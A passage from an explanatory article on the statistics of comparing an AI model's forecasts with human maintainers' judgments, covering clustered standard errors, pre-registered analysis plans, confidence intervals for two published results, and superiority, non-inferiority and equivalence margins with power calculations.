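Miller found a larger correction on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could move a score.

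Researchers can also reduce noise by asking the AI to forecast each case several times and averaging the *scores*. They shouldn't average the *probabilities* before scoring unless they also average the probabilities given by several maintainers, because averaging usually improves forecasts and would give the AI an advantage.

The researchers should publish all these choices in a plan before the first forecast. The plan should name the model and its reasoning effort, the main score, the number of cases and the treatment of missing answers. It should also fix the number of models. If 20 models were exactly as good as the maintainers and each was tested independently, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant difference. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

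The researchers can check the analysis by running it on two sets of answers from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this check. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the intervals around those evaluations' results should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

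### The margin of error in two published results

The same arithmetic applies to studies that already exist. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In TASTE, the best model scored 60% on 92 pairs, with a confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. But the pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so they are not fully independent, which Baig and colleagues list among the study's weaknesses. If the repetition doubled the variance, the interval would widen to about 46% to 74%.

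If we treat the model's score and the human baseline of 77% (from 85 pairs) as separate and the pairs as independent, the researchers' 17-point lead has a confidence interval of about 4 to 30 points. Doubling the variance widens the interval to between −2 and 36. Comparing the model and the researchers case by case might narrow it, but 92 pairs are too few to measure the gap well. Even if the pairs were independent and exactly one side was right on a quarter of them, a study of this size would have 80% power only for a gap of at least 14 points.

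Anthropic's 64% on 129 research moments has an interval of about 56% to 72%. The whole interval is above 50%, but it accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic selected the moments. The 20% on the 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well has an interval of 13% to 27%. Even if the true figures were at the top of both intervals, Claude Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if more than half of the moments were detours.

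### Better, equivalent or not much worse

A study may find no significant difference between the AI and the maintainers just because it was too small, so that result doesn't show that they are equally good. To claim that they are about equal, the researchers have to say beforehand how large a difference would matter.

Suppose they choose five percentage points. They can then test three claims with the 95% interval for the AI's accuracy minus the maintainers':

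- *Superiority*: the AI is better. The whole interval must lie above zero.
- *Non-inferiority*: the AI is not worse by more than the margin. The whole interval must lie above −5.
- *Equivalence*: neither side is better by more than the margin. The whole interval must lie between −5 and 5.

The margin should depend on what users gain by accepting slightly worse forecasts from the AI. If the AI saves a maintainer half an hour per change, at $119 an hour, it saves about $60,000 over 1,000 changes. An AI that is five percentage points less accurate would make 50 more wrong forecasts over those changes, so using it saves money overall if a wrong forecast costs less than about $1,200 on average. A five-point margin would be far too large for software that controls a pacemaker.

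If the two sides are equally accurate, the planned 1,480 cases give about 80% power to show non-inferiority with a five-point margin, but only about 60% power to show equivalence. Reaching 80% power for equivalence would require about 2,000 cases. With a three-point margin, non-inferiority alone would require about 4,100 cases for the same power.

The planned study would give an interval of about 3.5 points either side of the measured difference. The table shows which conclusions that interval would support about this AI model and these maintainers on risky changes. A study that used the Brier score would need a margin in Brier units, but the researchers would interpret the interval the same way.

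| AI's lead in percentage points (95% interval) | What the result would justify saying |
|---|---|
| +9 (5.5 to 12.5) | The AI is better, by more than the margin. |
| +4 (0.5 to 7.5) | The AI is better, but perhaps by too little to matter. |
| +2 (−1.5 to 5.5) | The AI is not worse by more than five points. It may or may not be better. |
| 0 (−3.5 to 3.5) | The two are equivalent to within five points. |
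| −2 (−5.5 to 1.5) | The AI is not better by more than five points. It may be worse by more than that. |
| −4 (−7.5 to −0.5) | The maintainers are better, but perhaps by too little to matter. |
| −9 (−12.5 to −5.5) | The maintainers are better, by more than the margin. |
| 0 (−10 to 10), from only 92 independent cases | The study was too small to show which is better or whether they are equivalent. |
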